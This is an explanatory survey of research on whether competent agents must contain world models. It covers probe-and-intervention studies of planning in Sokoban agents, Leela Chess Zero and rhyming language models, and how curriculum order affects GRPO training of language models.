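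Coping with changes takes strictly more knowledge than reaching new goals. Suppose that whenever the robot presses a switch, the corridor lights come on and the alarm sounds. To reach goals in that building, the robot only needs to know that the two happen together. If an electrician disconnects the lights, the robot also needs to know whether the lights controlled the alarm or the alarm controlled the lights, which it can't work out from the original probabilities.

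The 2024 theorem assumes that the agent's decisions do not affect the part of the environment that determines its score. This assumption fits a system that classifies X-rays but not a robot that opens doors. Richens and Everitt expected that it could be dropped, and Ceriscioli and Mohan have since proved a version for agents whose actions change their surroundings, in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (2025).

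The 2024 theorem also assumes that the agent is told of each change, as if someone had told the doctor about the treatment. The Alignment Forum post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* calls this unnatural, because real agents have to detect changes through their senses. Richens and Everitt answer that an agent that can adapt without being told could also adapt when told, by ignoring the information, so whatever an agent needs to handle announced changes, it also needs to handle unannounced ones. The theorem's conclusion therefore also applies to agents that are not told, but the theorem does not cover the extra work of noticing a change, which is what surprise-tracking is for.

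### Agents that toss coins or cannot see

The 2025 theorem assumes that an agent always makes the same choice in the same circumstances. This matters because a robot that tossed a coin to decide which arm to raise would succeed at least half as often as the best agent on every either-or goal. Its failure rate would therefore be at most 0.5, but its choices would reveal nothing about the door.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, proves that the probability can still be recovered from an agent that chooses partly at random, as long as δ is below 0.5, the limit marked by the coin-tosser. Such an agent still has to favour the likelier alternative when the gap is wide enough, and the probability can be inferred from these preferences. The guarantee is looser than for an agent that does not randomise. At depth 101, with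 δ at 0.4 and P at 0.5, the largest possible error is about 0.18 rather than 0.09. Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough for agents that do not randomise. Each of these goals offers only two fixed sequences, such as "the door opens on each of the next three pushes" or "it stays shut on each of the next ten".

Cifuentes's theorem for agents that cannot see their true state holds even in a building where every room looks identical. A competent robot there must contain the building's probabilities, even though it cannot tell the rooms apart. This follows from how the theorem defines success. The goals refer to the true state of the building, so the robot can reach one without ever finding out, and there is no deadline. A robot that wanders at random will eventually have pushed the right door ten times, so the only choice that requires intelligence is which arm to raise at the start.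 Cifuentes points out that if the goals referred only to what the robot observes, a perfect robot in this building would need to know nothing about it, and that a penalty for taking too long might also make the result false.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) instead defines the tests by what the agent observes. The agent then no longer has to contain the hidden probabilities, because different hidden workings can produce the same observations. But its memory must distinguish any two histories that call for clearly different predictions. For example, suppose two corridors look alike but only one ends at a locked door. A robot that has to bet on whether it will find a locked door must remember which way it came.

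Nayebi also replaces the requirement that the agent be competent at every goal with a limit on its average shortfall across the test goals. If the more likely alternative has an 85 per cent chance, a robot that picks the wrong arm with probability w loses a fraction of about 0.82w of the best possible success rate. A robot that loses 5 per cent therefore picks the wrong arm at most about 6 per cent of the time. This explains why the method worked in the earlier experiment on agents that failed some goals completely.

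### The older good regulator theorem

The idea that successful control requires a model is much older than these proofs. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) studied regulators, devices such as thermostats that hold some quantity steady. They presented a theorem that any regulator "maximally both successful and simple" must match the structure of what it regulates, and concluded that making a model is necessary. The paper has more than 1,700 citations, according to *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, an introduction on the forum LessWrong.

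As Richens and Everitt explain, Conant and Ashby's theorem shows only that there is a best regulator whose action is a fixed function of the system's state, and that function may be trivial. If a tank's valve has five settings, and one keeps the water level perfectly steady however hard it rains, the best and simplest regulator leaves the valve at that setting. Its action is a constant function of the rainfall, so Conant and Ashby's definition counts it as a model of the rain. In his 2021 essay *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, John Wentworth says their paper may have the most misleading title and summary he had seen on a work of mathematics.

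Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, makes the same complaint more generally, arguing that this definition of an internal model also fits systems that use none. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, keep the spirit of the original theorem but prove that an observer can interpret any agent that succeeds at a regulation task as having a model. Even a thermostat qualifies under this interpretation, so the result cannot help to distinguish a planner from a memoriser.

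The 2025 theorem avoids this problem because a constant response does not meet its conditions. The robot has to switch arms at the right value of k for each door. An outsider recovers numbers that can be checked against the building.

### Whether any real agent qualifies

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, dispute the assumption that an agent has one failure rate across all goals. They prove that no imperfect agent can keep to such a rate, however lenient, if there is no limit on how deep goals can be. Their proof covers only agents that choose actions deterministically from the current state and the goal. Small losses compound, so an agent that does 1 per cent worse than the best at a single repeated step falls to half the best success rate after 69 repetitions.

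This criticism is less damaging than it sounds, because the 2025 theorem applies only up to a fixed maximum depth. An agent may well perform well enough at depth 50 and fail at depth 5,000. Nayebi's average-case version weakens the assumption further. The criticism does apply to the slogan that general agents contain a world model, if that means one accurate picture of everything. Lu and colleagues argue that a realistic agent knows some transitions well and others badly, and they give guarantees for individual transitions.

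They illustrate this in a maze of 625 cells. They certified some transitions that the agent handled well, then placed a key and a door at certified spots and a pen and paper at spots that had failed. The agent fetched the key and opened the door by near-optimal routes, but often got stuck in loops on the way to the pen and paper. An agent can therefore be wrong about much of its environment while still being right about everything a particular task depends on.

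Their error bound is tighter than the original when agents are nearly perfect and goals are moderately deep. In their tests at n = 100, it was 0.67 per cent, compared with 5.31 per cent for the original. This advantage disappears at larger failure rates. For δ = 0.2 and P = 0.5, their bound never drops below 0.08, however deep the goals are, while the original keeps shrinking as goals get deeper. Their method also needs the true probability, or a good estimate of it, to certify a transition. They argue that some outside check of this kind is unavoidable, because for any incompetent agent one can construct a false environment in which its behaviour would look competent.

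### Information, planning and training

*summary of robust agents learn causal world model* also objects to the phrase "world model", which suggests to many readers a distinct part of the agent that the agent consults. The theorem is about behaviour. An outsider can reconstruct a model from the agent's choices, but that does not show whether the agent uses one. Richens and colleagues accept this for the 2025 theorem, which they say establishes that the policy encodes the model, not that the agent plans with it.

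An agent could contain a world model without using it to predict anything. Suppose a robot works in an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, which has 2,000 transition probabilities. For each probability and each number of pushes, the robot stores the value of k at which to change arms. It would pass every either-or test by looking up one number, without predicting or comparing anything. The table would still count as a world model, because it would be a coarse copy of the environment's probabilities. To find out whether a network uses such information when it chooses, researchers have to look inside it and alter what they find.

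The theorem also doesn't address how an agent became competent. It applies equally to a robot trained on ever larger buildings, a robot trained on the same buildings in random order, and a robot programmed by hand. If training produces competence at many deep goals, the agent must contain the information about its environment, but the theorem doesn't establish whether harder tasks, a better order or simply more practice would produce that competence. Richens and Everitt say that training across many environments gives agents an incentive to learn a causal model, but that an incentive does not guarantee learning. If the training data fit two causal structures equally well, the agent cannot learn which is right, however much reward it receives.

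The incentive also covers only what the tasks test. Nayebi notes that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must draw distinctions its goals never test. If a thousand hard searches all depend on the same few doors, a robot may learn nothing about the other doors in the building.

The theorem does not test persistence. The robot can return to the door without penalty or time limit, and the chosen goal may require a push that fails to open the door. Since even random wandering eventually brings the robot back, it never has to decide whether another attempt is worth making.

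## Do networks trained only on reward learn to plan inside?

Researchers have looked inside trained networks to find out whether training on reward taught them to plan, most thoroughly in agents that play Sokoban. In this puzzle video game, the player walks around a small walled grid and pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and a single wrong push can make the level unsolvable. This makes Sokoban hard for an agent that always makes the move that looks best now.

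### An agent with no built-in planner

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained an agent to play Sokoban using model-free RL, meaning it had no separate part for predicting the results of its moves and no procedure for searching through possible moves. The agent earned 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for each box it put on a target. It lost 1 point for pushing a box off a target and a small amount for every step.

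Its network, a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), has a memory laid out like the board. Each of its three layers stores 32 numbers for every square and updates them mainly from the numbers for neighbouring squares. The network runs all three layers three times before each move. This layout suits grid puzzles, but it has no built-in planning procedure.

After a billion steps of training, the DRC agent solved 99 per cent of levels it had never seen. Three agents with built-in planning solved between 56 and 84 per cent. The DRC agent had trained only on levels with four boxes, yet its performance fell by just 3.5 per cent on levels with seven.

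In another test, the agent had to stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level while its network kept running. It then solved about 5 per cent more levels of medium difficulty. The board did not change during the wait, so the extra computation must have helped. That computation could be planning or some other calculation that improves with repetition.

### Reading a plan out of the network

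Bush and colleagues trained an agent of the same design and applied their three-part test, in which an agent must form plans, evaluate them and act on them. They guessed that a Sokoban plan might consist of two facts about each square, the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. The researchers found the correct values by letting the agent play the level to the end.

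They then trained probes, which are very simple classifiers that try to predict something from the numbers inside a network. If g is the list of 32 numbers that one layer holds for a square, the probe gives each possible answer k a score of

score(k) = w_k · g

and picks the answer with the highest score. The probe learns each list of weights, w_k, from examples. Five answers need only 160 weights, far too few to solve a Sokoban level, so a successful probe must be reading off something that the network has already worked out.

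The researchers graded the probes by F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is lowered by both false alarms and misses. The middle-layer probe for box pushes scored between 0.91 and 0.93 for each of the four directions. A similar probe given only the contents of the square scored 0 for three directions and 0.31 for the fourth. The middle-layer probe for the agent's own steps scored about 0.82.

The probe's outputs, drawn as arrows on the board, form chains that link boxes to targets. Several chains grow at once, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In one handmade level, the first arrows showed a box moving down a corridor to a nearby target. That route was short, but the box would have blocked the corridor and kept the agent from getting behind the box. A few passes later, the arrows showed a longer route that worked. When the researchers made the agent wait for five steps,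 the arrows steadily became better predictions of what it did afterwards.

This is good evidence that the network forms plans. The evidence that it evaluates them is weaker, because it consists mostly of examples like the corridor. An agent that evaluated its plans would drop a bad route for a good one, but the arrows do not show why the network dropped the bad route.

### Changing the plan

A sceptic can object that a probe may find information that the agent never uses. The arrows could be a by-product of whatever really chooses the moves, just as a clerk's diary might predict the manager's day without controlling it. Bush and colleagues answered this by changing the numbers and watching what the agent did. To make a square's memory look more like answer k, they added the probe's own weights to it:

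g′ = g + w_k

The experiment used 200 levels in which the agent could walk a short route or a long one, and another 200 in which it could push a box along a short route or a long one. To make the agent take the long route, the researchers added the pattern for "never" to the squares of the short route and the pattern for the long route's direction to the squares at its start. Depending on the layer they altered, the agent walked the long way in 90 to 99 per cent of levels and pushed the box the long way in 56 to 81 per cent. With random patterns of similar size, it took the long way in 28 to 34 per cent of levels when walking and 4 to 32 per cent when pushing.

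The random patterns matter because it is not very hard to make an agent do worse. A further experiment made the agent do better. In these levels, one box stands next to a target at the mouth of a corridor, and another box and target lie at the far end. Pushing the first box straight onto its target seals the corridor. The agent solved none of 200 such levels unaided, but it solved most of them when it had to wait first. The researchers then skipped the wait and added the pattern for "the agent will step here" at the corridor's mouth, and the agent solved levels that it otherwise failed. Random damage would be unlikely to have that effect, so the result is strong evidence that the agent acts on its plans. The effect depended on the layer, and in the middle layer, changing the planned push worked no better than a random change.

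The plans appeared early in training. Bush and colleagues saved a copy of the network every million steps for the first 50 million of its 250 million training steps. Probes read plans more accurately in the copies that gained more from waiting. Many abilities improve together early in training, so this correlation would be weak evidence by itself, but it fits the results of the interventions.

The researchers also found plans that they could read and alter to steer the agent in a single-layer DRC with nine passes per move and a nine-layer DRC with one pass. Waiting helped the single-layer agent solve only 0.8 per cent more medium levels, compared with 5.3 per cent for the nine-layer one. A ResNet, a common type of network with no memory between moves, seemed to improve its plan from layer to layer instead of from pass to pass. Interventions worked on it too, but the researchers call these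 results preliminary.

Their evidence from Mini PacMan, a maze game with food and ghosts, is weaker. The probe for the agent's steps over the rest of the game found little. After some experimenting, the researchers could read which squares the agent would visit in the next 16 steps. They did not try to change those plans, so the result covers only the first part of the test. It suggests that the agent plans less far ahead when moving ghosts make the distant future hard to predict.

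### Prediction without influence

Mohammad Taufeeque's team ran a larger set of interventions on Sokoban's hard levels in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*. For each probe, they compared how well it predicted the agent's future with how often the agent's action changed when they changed what the probe read. The last column counts an intervention as successful if it worked for any of the alternatives they tried, because the agent often resisted making pushes that would obviously jam a box.

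| What the probe predicts | F1 score | Changed the action, on average | Changed the action, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86% | 49% | 83% |
| Direction of the agent | 72% | 7% | 21% |
| Which box moves next | 74% | 6% | 15% |
| Which target fills next | 54% | 5% | 13% |

The sceptic is therefore right about most of these probes. The third predicts the next box fairly well, yet altering what it reads hardly affects the agent. Only the box directions look like a plan the agent follows, and their probe could predict over 90 per cent of them 50 steps ahead. Bush and colleagues found a similar mismatch in their nine-layer network, where probes read box plans more accurately at layer eight but interventions worked much better at layer six.

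A failed intervention can also mislead, because the researchers may have changed the wrong numbers. The team later improved its poor result for the agent's direction by finding a better place to intervene.

### Walking in circles to gain time

The same study explains why the agent sometimes walks in a small circle without touching any box, although it loses 0.1 points for every step. Most of these circles begin in the first five steps of a level, when a bad push does the most harm. The agent's plans were worse when a circle began than at comparable moments, with an F1 score of 51 per cent against 68 per cent, and they improved faster while it circled.

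Forcing the agent to wait for six steps at the start removed about three-quarters of the early circles. The researchers also retrained the agent with a "wait" action that had a smaller penalty than moving, and it replaced many of the circles with waits. They concluded that most circles give the network time to work on its plan.

The network's circling is the most direct sign in the Sokoban studies that reward can favour planning itself. Circling immediately loses points and moves no boxes, but training kept it because the network used the time to plan and then did better on the levels.

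### How the network builds a route

These experiments did not settle whether the agent searches among several plans or only refines one. The team had found no sign that the agent held two plans at once, and no number that ranked plans, but they had low confidence in this negative result. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) then worked out much of the mechanism from the weights.

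Each of the network's three layers holds 32 numbers per square, which makes 96 maps of the board, called channels. In 59 of them, a high value on a square means roughly "a box (or the agent) will leave this square in this direction". The researchers call these path channels. When they erased what the path channels carried from one step to the next, the share of levels solved fell by 58 per cent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 11 per cent, and to 37 path channels chosen at random, by 41 per cent.

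The plan starts as short segments beside boxes and targets. Some of the network's weights extend each segment one square in its direction, and others let it turn a corner. Together, these weights encode where a push will take a box, which is part of a world model. Walls and other obstacles add negative values, which the same weights carry back along the segment, erasing it. If there are two possible routes for a box, each suppresses the other until only the stronger remains. In a level with two equally good routes, both were visible at first, but soon only one remained. After the researchers cut the connections between the two directions, both routes stayed active.

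The network therefore represents competing plans and selects between them, at least sometimes. It also predicts whether a route will run into an obstacle, but it doesn't seem to estimate how many points each route will earn. It usually selects a shorter route because the two ends of that route meet sooner, and the researchers used this to make the agent choose the longer of two routes.

Taufeeque and colleagues regard the network as a real example of what Hubinger and colleagues called a mesa-optimiser, a trained network that itself searches. That seems fair if a search this simple counts. The method generalises to larger boards. The agent had trained on 10-by-10 boards, but it could solve a 40-by-40 level after the team strengthened its route-extending weights by a factor of 1.4. The main features also appeared in four other networks that the team trained separately.

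### Looking ahead in chess

Chess networks provide a test in a richer game, though not a test of reward alone. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied the network inside Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess program, with the program's hand-written search switched off. But the network had learned by imitating the results of earlier searches, which involved looking ahead.

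They used activation patching, which needs no probe. They made a small change to a chess puzzle, such as adding a pawn, that altered the best move. They then ran the network on both positions and copied its internal numbers for one square from the altered run into the original one. If the network then gave the right move a lower probability, that square had held information it needed.

One important square was where the player's piece would land on their next turn, after the opponent's reply. Patching that square in a middle layer lowered the odds of the correct move enough to cut a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. The largest effect from any unrelated square would, on average, cut it from 50 to 37 per cent. A probe also predicted that later move with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

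The researchers then blocked the connections that could carry information about what the piece would do from its landing square. In 60 per cent of puzzles, the network's output then favoured the correct move substantially less. The network therefore represents a future move, takes account of some of its consequences and uses the result, so there is some evidence that it meets every part of the test. However, Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play and did not test whether the network compares several. They also chose hard puzzles that Leela solved, so they cannot say how often it looks ahead in ordinary play.

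Looking ahead does not always decide the move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) decoded the move that each layer of the same network favoured. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer favoured the correct move but the final layer chose a different one. The look-ahead mechanism was working normally in these puzzles. In 97 per cent of them, the network's own estimate of the winner favoured the position after the correct move it had rejected.

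The rejected moves were mostly sacrifices, and the later layers tended to favour safe, quiet moves. When Sandmann and colleagues shifted the network's numbers away from that preference, it played the right move in 71.7 per cent of the puzzles. A trained network can therefore contain both look-ahead and rules of thumb, and the rules of thumb can override the look-ahead, so an agent that passes all three parts of the test on one problem may not follow its plan on the next.

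### Choosing the rhyme first

Language models learn mainly by predicting text, so finding plans inside them would not show that reward creates planning. But studies of these models do show how much the results depend on the intervention used. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku picks its rhyme words in advance. Several teams have since looked for the same behavior in models with public weights.

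*What's the plan?* (2026) divides the planning of a rhyming couplet into two stages. In the forward stage, at the end of the first line, the model represents the coming rhyme. In the backward stage, it chooses the words of the second line to lead up to that rhyme. Using interventions on 23 models, the paper reports evidence of planning across a wide range of model sizes.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) found only partial evidence of planning in the Qwen-3 family. The experiment weakened the features for one rhyme sound at the end of a poem's first line and strengthened those for another. The larger models, with 8 to 14 billion weights, switched to the new rhyme, but the words before it did not necessarily fit it any better, as they should have if the models had planned the line around that rhyme.

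Ma and Rui (2026) are more sceptical still. In *Where's the Plan?*, they tested more than ten sizes of model from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. Probes could read the coming rhyme at the line break in all three families, and more clearly in larger models. But patching the line break affected the rhyme in only one model, Gemma-3-27B. The others relied throughout on the first line's rhyme word, which was still available when they produced the rhyme.

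This may explain why the Qwen models switched rhymes without preparing for them. Changing the sound at the end of the first line could change what the model attends to in the earlier text, without any plan. For most of these models, the evidence doesn't meet even the first part of the test, because a model can have information about a future word without planning to reach it.

### Did hard levels produce the planning?

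None of these studies trained agents on levels of different difficulty and then compared their planning. Guez and colleagues came closest. They trained one copy of the DRC on ordinary, unfiltered levels and another on medium levels, which a trained agent had failed ten times in a row, then tested both copies on medium levels. But they compared only how many levels each copy solved, and a higher score can come from better rules of thumb as well as from better planning. Running the interventions on both copies would have tested whether training on harder levels leads to more planning.

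The researchers did vary the number of training levels. With 10,000 levels, the three-layer DRC did 6.5 percentage points worse on new levels than on familiar ones. For a single-layer version with one pass per move, the gap was 33.5 points. This version had only about 14 per cent fewer weights but did about a third of the computation, so limited storage probably doesn't explain its larger gap. The result supports the earlier argument that a network needs enough computation at run time to do more than memorise, although the experiment measured generalisation, not planning.

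The agents in which researchers found plans had trained on the unfiltered levels, the easiest of the three sets, with no schedule of increasing difficulty. Planning can therefore appear without a trainer making the tasks harder over time. Even the easiest set contained 900,000 different layouts in which a wrong push could make the level unsolvable, so the result fits the idea that variety and irreversible mistakes favour planning, but it cannot separate their effects.

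Difficulty did affect how much the trained agent gained from planning. In Taufeeque's first study, making the agent wait helped more on levels with longer solutions. Most of the benefit appeared within the first 70 million training steps. After that, it grew slightly on hard levels and slowly shrank on medium ones. The researchers suggest that the agent had learned when to stop and think on medium levels, and so gained less from being made to wait.

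## Why does the order of difficulty matter to what training can strengthen?

The Sokoban agents may not have needed a curriculum because they earned a point for each box they got onto a target, which even an agent early in training sometimes manages. Developers often train language models with a reward for the final outcome alone. A model trained this way learns nothing from a task it always fails, so the order of the tasks can determine whether it ever learns from the hard ones.

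### Scoring attempts against each other

A standard method for this kind of training is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. The model makes several attempts at the same problem, and a program checks each answer. If attempt i earns reward r_i, its score, called the advantage, is

A_i = (r_i − group's average reward) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

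The advantage replaces the total reward G in the REINFORCE rule, so training reinforces above-average attempts and discourages below-average ones.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts and only one is right. The average reward is 0.125, the right attempt gets an advantage of about +2.65, and each wrong one gets −0.38. If four are right, the advantages are +1 and −1. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero. The same happens if all eight succeed. (Some versions also penalise the model for drifting from an earlier copy of itself. That penalty still acts on such groups, but it carries no information about the task.)

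Now suppose a task has 20 dependent steps and the model gets each one right 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others. It completes the task in 0.8²⁰, or about 1.2 per cent, of attempts. A group of eight contains at least one success about 9 per cent of the time, and the other 91 per cent of groups teach nothing. A five-step version succeeds about 33 per cent of the time, and about 96 per cent of groups contain both a success and a failure. The same calculation for other cases gives the share of groups that are informative in this sense:

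| Reliability per step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 96% | 60% | 9% |
| 90% | 98% | 97% | 65% |
| 95% | 87% | 98% | 97% |
| 99% | 33% | 55% | 80% |

A rising curriculum moves down and to the right through this table. The model starts on five-step tasks. By the time it is 95 per cent reliable, 20-step tasks are as informative as the five-step ones were at the start. If it stayed on five-step tasks until it was 99 per cent reliable, training would waste two-thirds of its groups.

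Uninformative groups are common in real runs. In *RL with Learnable Textual Feedback* (2026), a small Llama model trained on basic programming tasks got no signal from 74 per cent of its groups, and 83 per cent of all its attempts earned no reward. If those failures had been spread evenly across the tasks, all four attempts in a group would have failed only about 47 per cent of the time, so the successes were probably concentrated on the easier tasks. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a run that began with a task far beyond the model. Its reward was still flat after 156 steps, and the same set-up began to improve only when it started from an easier task.

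### Rising curricula in practice

Pant, Tonmoy and Fu (2026), in *When Does Closed-Loop Curriculum Adaptation Help GRPO?*, tested curricula on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines numbers to reach a target. They trained a Llama model with 3 billion weights on puzzles with two to five numbers, using the same number of attempts in every run. Averaged over four runs, plain GRPO scored 26.4 per cent, a fixed easy-to-hard schedule scored 35.0 per cent, and a schedule that adjusted its pace to the model's progress scored 42.4 per cent.

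Plain GRPO's low average came from two runs that collapsed to 7.7 per cent. The other two averaged 45.1 per cent, slightly above the fixed schedule's 43.2 per cent with the same random seeds. The fixed schedule therefore seems to have helped mainly by preventing failed runs. Pant and colleagues do not claim that the ranking is statistically significant, because the scores varied widely and each method had only four runs.

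Li, Chen and Lu (2026), in *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far*, studied how far the difficulty should rise. They trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights on GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems, and repeatedly measured each problem's difficulty by how often the model solved it. Difficulty changed quickly. Of 270 problems of medium difficulty at the start of an ordinary run, only 56 were still medium at the end.

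One version of the training always used problems that the current model solved in three to five of eight attempts. It scored 64.5 per cent on the test, about the same as plain GRPO. Another version started with easier problems and moved on to ones solved in two to four of eight attempts, which raised the score to 65.9 per cent. Adding a further stage, with problems solved in one to three of eight attempts, lowered it to about 64 per cent. These differences are small, but the final drop appeared in all three runs. Every group of attempts in the hardest band contained both successes and failures, so a lack of signal cannot explain the drop, and training on a group that gives GRPO a signal can still teach the model something unhelpful.

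Mordig and colleagues, by contrast, found that easy-to-hard and random order worked equally well. But before training, their Llama model could already solve nearly half of one set of long puzzles. A model in that position gets informative groups in any order. Order should matter most when the hard tasks start out of reach. (Systems such as POET and XLand apply the same principle to simulated worlds, by generating tasks that the current agents can sometimes manage.)

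### Chaining short problems into long ones

Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) found in *H1* that it is far too optimistic to assume that a model which gets better at single steps also gets better at long sequences of them. The table of informative groups relies on that assumption. They joined GSM8K problems into chains in which each answer supplies a number for the next problem. In one chain, a babysitter's earnings of $10 are used to set the price of a wallet at $100, the buyer is $5 short, and that 5 becomes the number of pages in each letter someone writes. The model earns a reward only if the last answer is right.

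A Qwen model with 3 billion weights solved 82.8 per cent of single problems. If errors were independent, it should have solved 68.5 per cent of two-problem chains, but it solved 35.1 per cent. Motwani and colleagues therefore describe the chance of still being right after step j as

s_j = p · σ_j · s_{j−1}

where p is the reliability on a single problem and σ_j is the extra reliability needed to carry results correctly to that depth. For the untrained model, σ₂ comes out at about 0.51. Since σ is whatever p fails to explain, it may also include side effects of the chaining, such as awkward numbers.

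They then trained the model for 200 steps on single problems, 200 on chains of two, and so on up to five. For comparison, they spent the same computation on single problems only, on a random mixture of all five lengths, and on chains of five only. The table gives the percentage of test chains solved:

| Training | 1 problem | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.8 | 35.1 | 20.1 | 6.7 | 3.6 |
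| Single problems only | 86.8 | 37.1 | 21.4 | 6.7 | 3.9 |
| Random mixture | 82.8 | 12.7 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Chains of five only | 82.7 | 43.4 | 20.4 | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| Curriculum from one to five | 86.0 | 58.5 | 36.4 | 18.8 | 9.8 |

More practice on single problems raised p but left σ₂ at about 0.49, while the curriculum raised σ₂ to about 0.79. As in Men and colleagues' crafting tasks, practice on short problems was not enough for long ones, but here reward strengthened the missing skill once the model succeeded some of the time. The model improved at keeping track of intermediate results, which helps with planning but does not require comparing alternative courses of action.

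The comparison with the random mixture is the closest test here of order alone. A shortage of informative groups should slow learning, but the model trained on the mixture became much worse than it was before training. Something else seems to have gone wrong in that run, so the comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of order.

Motwani and colleagues also prove a result about how much training a curriculum saves, using a simplified model in which the clarity of the learning signal is proportional to the number of attempts times the success rate. If training uses only tasks of the full length H, the success rate falls exponentially as H grows, and the number of attempts needed for a useful update rises just as fast. At 80 per cent reliability per step, a model succeeds about once in 87 attempts at 20 steps and once in about 7,500 at 40 steps.

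A curriculum adds one step at a time and moves on when the model has nearly mastered it. To complete a 20-step task half the time, the model must succeed at each step about 96.6 per cent of the time. Most attempts at the newest step then succeed, and the model learns mainly from the failures, which happen about once in 29 attempts. For a 40-step task at the same success rate, they happen about once in 58. The number of attempts needed per update therefore grows in proportion to the length of the task, and the total training needed grows polynomially instead of exponentially.

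The proof assumes that separate parameters control the skill needed at each depth, that the model does not forget earlier steps, and that learning does not slow too sharply as the model nears mastery. It also shows that rewarding every correct step would bring the same saving. The saving comes from keeping success achievable, and an easy-to-hard order is only one way to do that.

Some of the improvement carried over to other tasks. On a 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard contest for school students, curriculum training raised the model's score from 5.1 to 10.5 per cent, while RL on single problems raised it to 6.9. Curriculum training also raised its propositional logic score from 22.9 to 47.1 per cent, though scores on geometry and a simulation game fell slightly. The gains suggest that the training strengthened more than a technique specific to chained sums.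 None of the tests measured whether the model kept trying after a setback.

### Giving more feedback instead

Developers can also leave the task unchanged and make the environment more helpful. Yuan, Jin and Cao (2026) did this in *Environments as Scaffold* with Qwen models that carried out science experiments in a text-based world or used software tools for a customer. In the first half of training, the environment sometimes suggested an action, such as entering the laboratory. In the second half, it sometimes added information about the state of the task, such as how much of it was complete. A pilot experiment had shown that suggestions worked better early and extra information worked better late.

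The researchers tested the agents without the extra feedback. Across two model sizes and three training algorithms, agents trained with it scored 2.8 percentage points higher on average than agents trained without it, so they had learned something they could use after the feedback stopped. In the science world, a model with 4 billion weights scored 3.9 per cent before training, 28.9 per cent after ordinary GRPO and 34.4 per cent after GRPO with the extra feedback.

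Group-relative scoring limits how such hints can be given. If only some attempts in a group get a useful hint, the advantages in that group partly reflect which attempts happened to get it. Yuan and colleagues found that training became unstable when they varied the feedback within a group, and improved steadily when every attempt in the same situation got the same feedback.

The help also made all three of the smaller agents worse at tasks in which the customer had left out essential information, with one falling from 41 to 34 per cent. The larger agents stayed level or improved on these tasks. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the hints taught some agents to follow cues when they should have questioned the request. If so, feedback that helps an agent succeed can weaken its surprise-tracking.

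Enriched feedback, like a curriculum that starts too hard, teaches agents nothing if they never earn a reward. This happened in AppWorld, a harder environment made up of simulated apps. Yuan and colleagues compared their method with ordinary training, not with a curriculum, so we don't know whether it saves more than a curriculum does.

### New abilities, or more reliable old ones?

Since GRPO strengthens only what a model already does occasionally, researchers disagree about whether it can create an ability or only make an existing one more reliable. The dispute grew after *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) described a model called R1-Zero. DeepSeek started with a base model that had only learned to predict text, then applied GRPO with 16 attempts per question, rewarding correct answers and a simple format. R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent.

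R1-Zero was rewarded only for its final answers, but its responses also became much longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches. In one example, an intermediate version breaks off halfway through solving an equation, writes "Wait, wait", and goes back over the steps. This looks like surprise-tracking followed by persistence.

DeepSeek says hard questions were one key to the result, but it did not train a second model on easy ones for comparison. It also doubled the maximum length of a response after 8,200 training steps, and both length and accuracy jumped at that point, so the growth was not entirely spontaneous. The base model had already been trained on a great deal of mathematical reasoning, including web pages with many answers written by OpenAI's models. Reward may have made the model check its work more often, which it already did to some extent.

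*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests for new abilities by giving models many tries at each problem. Its measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose a base model has a 2 per cent chance of solving each of two problems on any one attempt. Its pass@1 is 2 per cent and its pass@256 is about 99 per cent. Suppose RL then raises the chance to 80 per cent on one problem and lowers it to zero on the other. Pass@1 rises to 40 per cent because the model is more reliable on average, but pass@256 falls to 50 per cent because the model can now solve only one of the two problems.

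Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. RL-trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but their base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion weights led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. On AIME, a base model could solve nearly every problem that its RL-trained version could. In one run, the share of training problems solved in a single attempt rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell. Distillation, which trains a model on solutions written by a stronger one, did widen the range of problems the trained model could solve.

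Guessing alone probably doesn't explain the base model's success, although a model with hundreds of tries will guess some answers correctly. The researchers read the solutions to the GSM8K problems that the base model solved least often, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25. The programming results also support this, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck. The evidence that every line of reasoning after RL was already present in the base model is weaker, since it depends partly on the probability the base model assigned to the RL-trained model's answers to just two problems.

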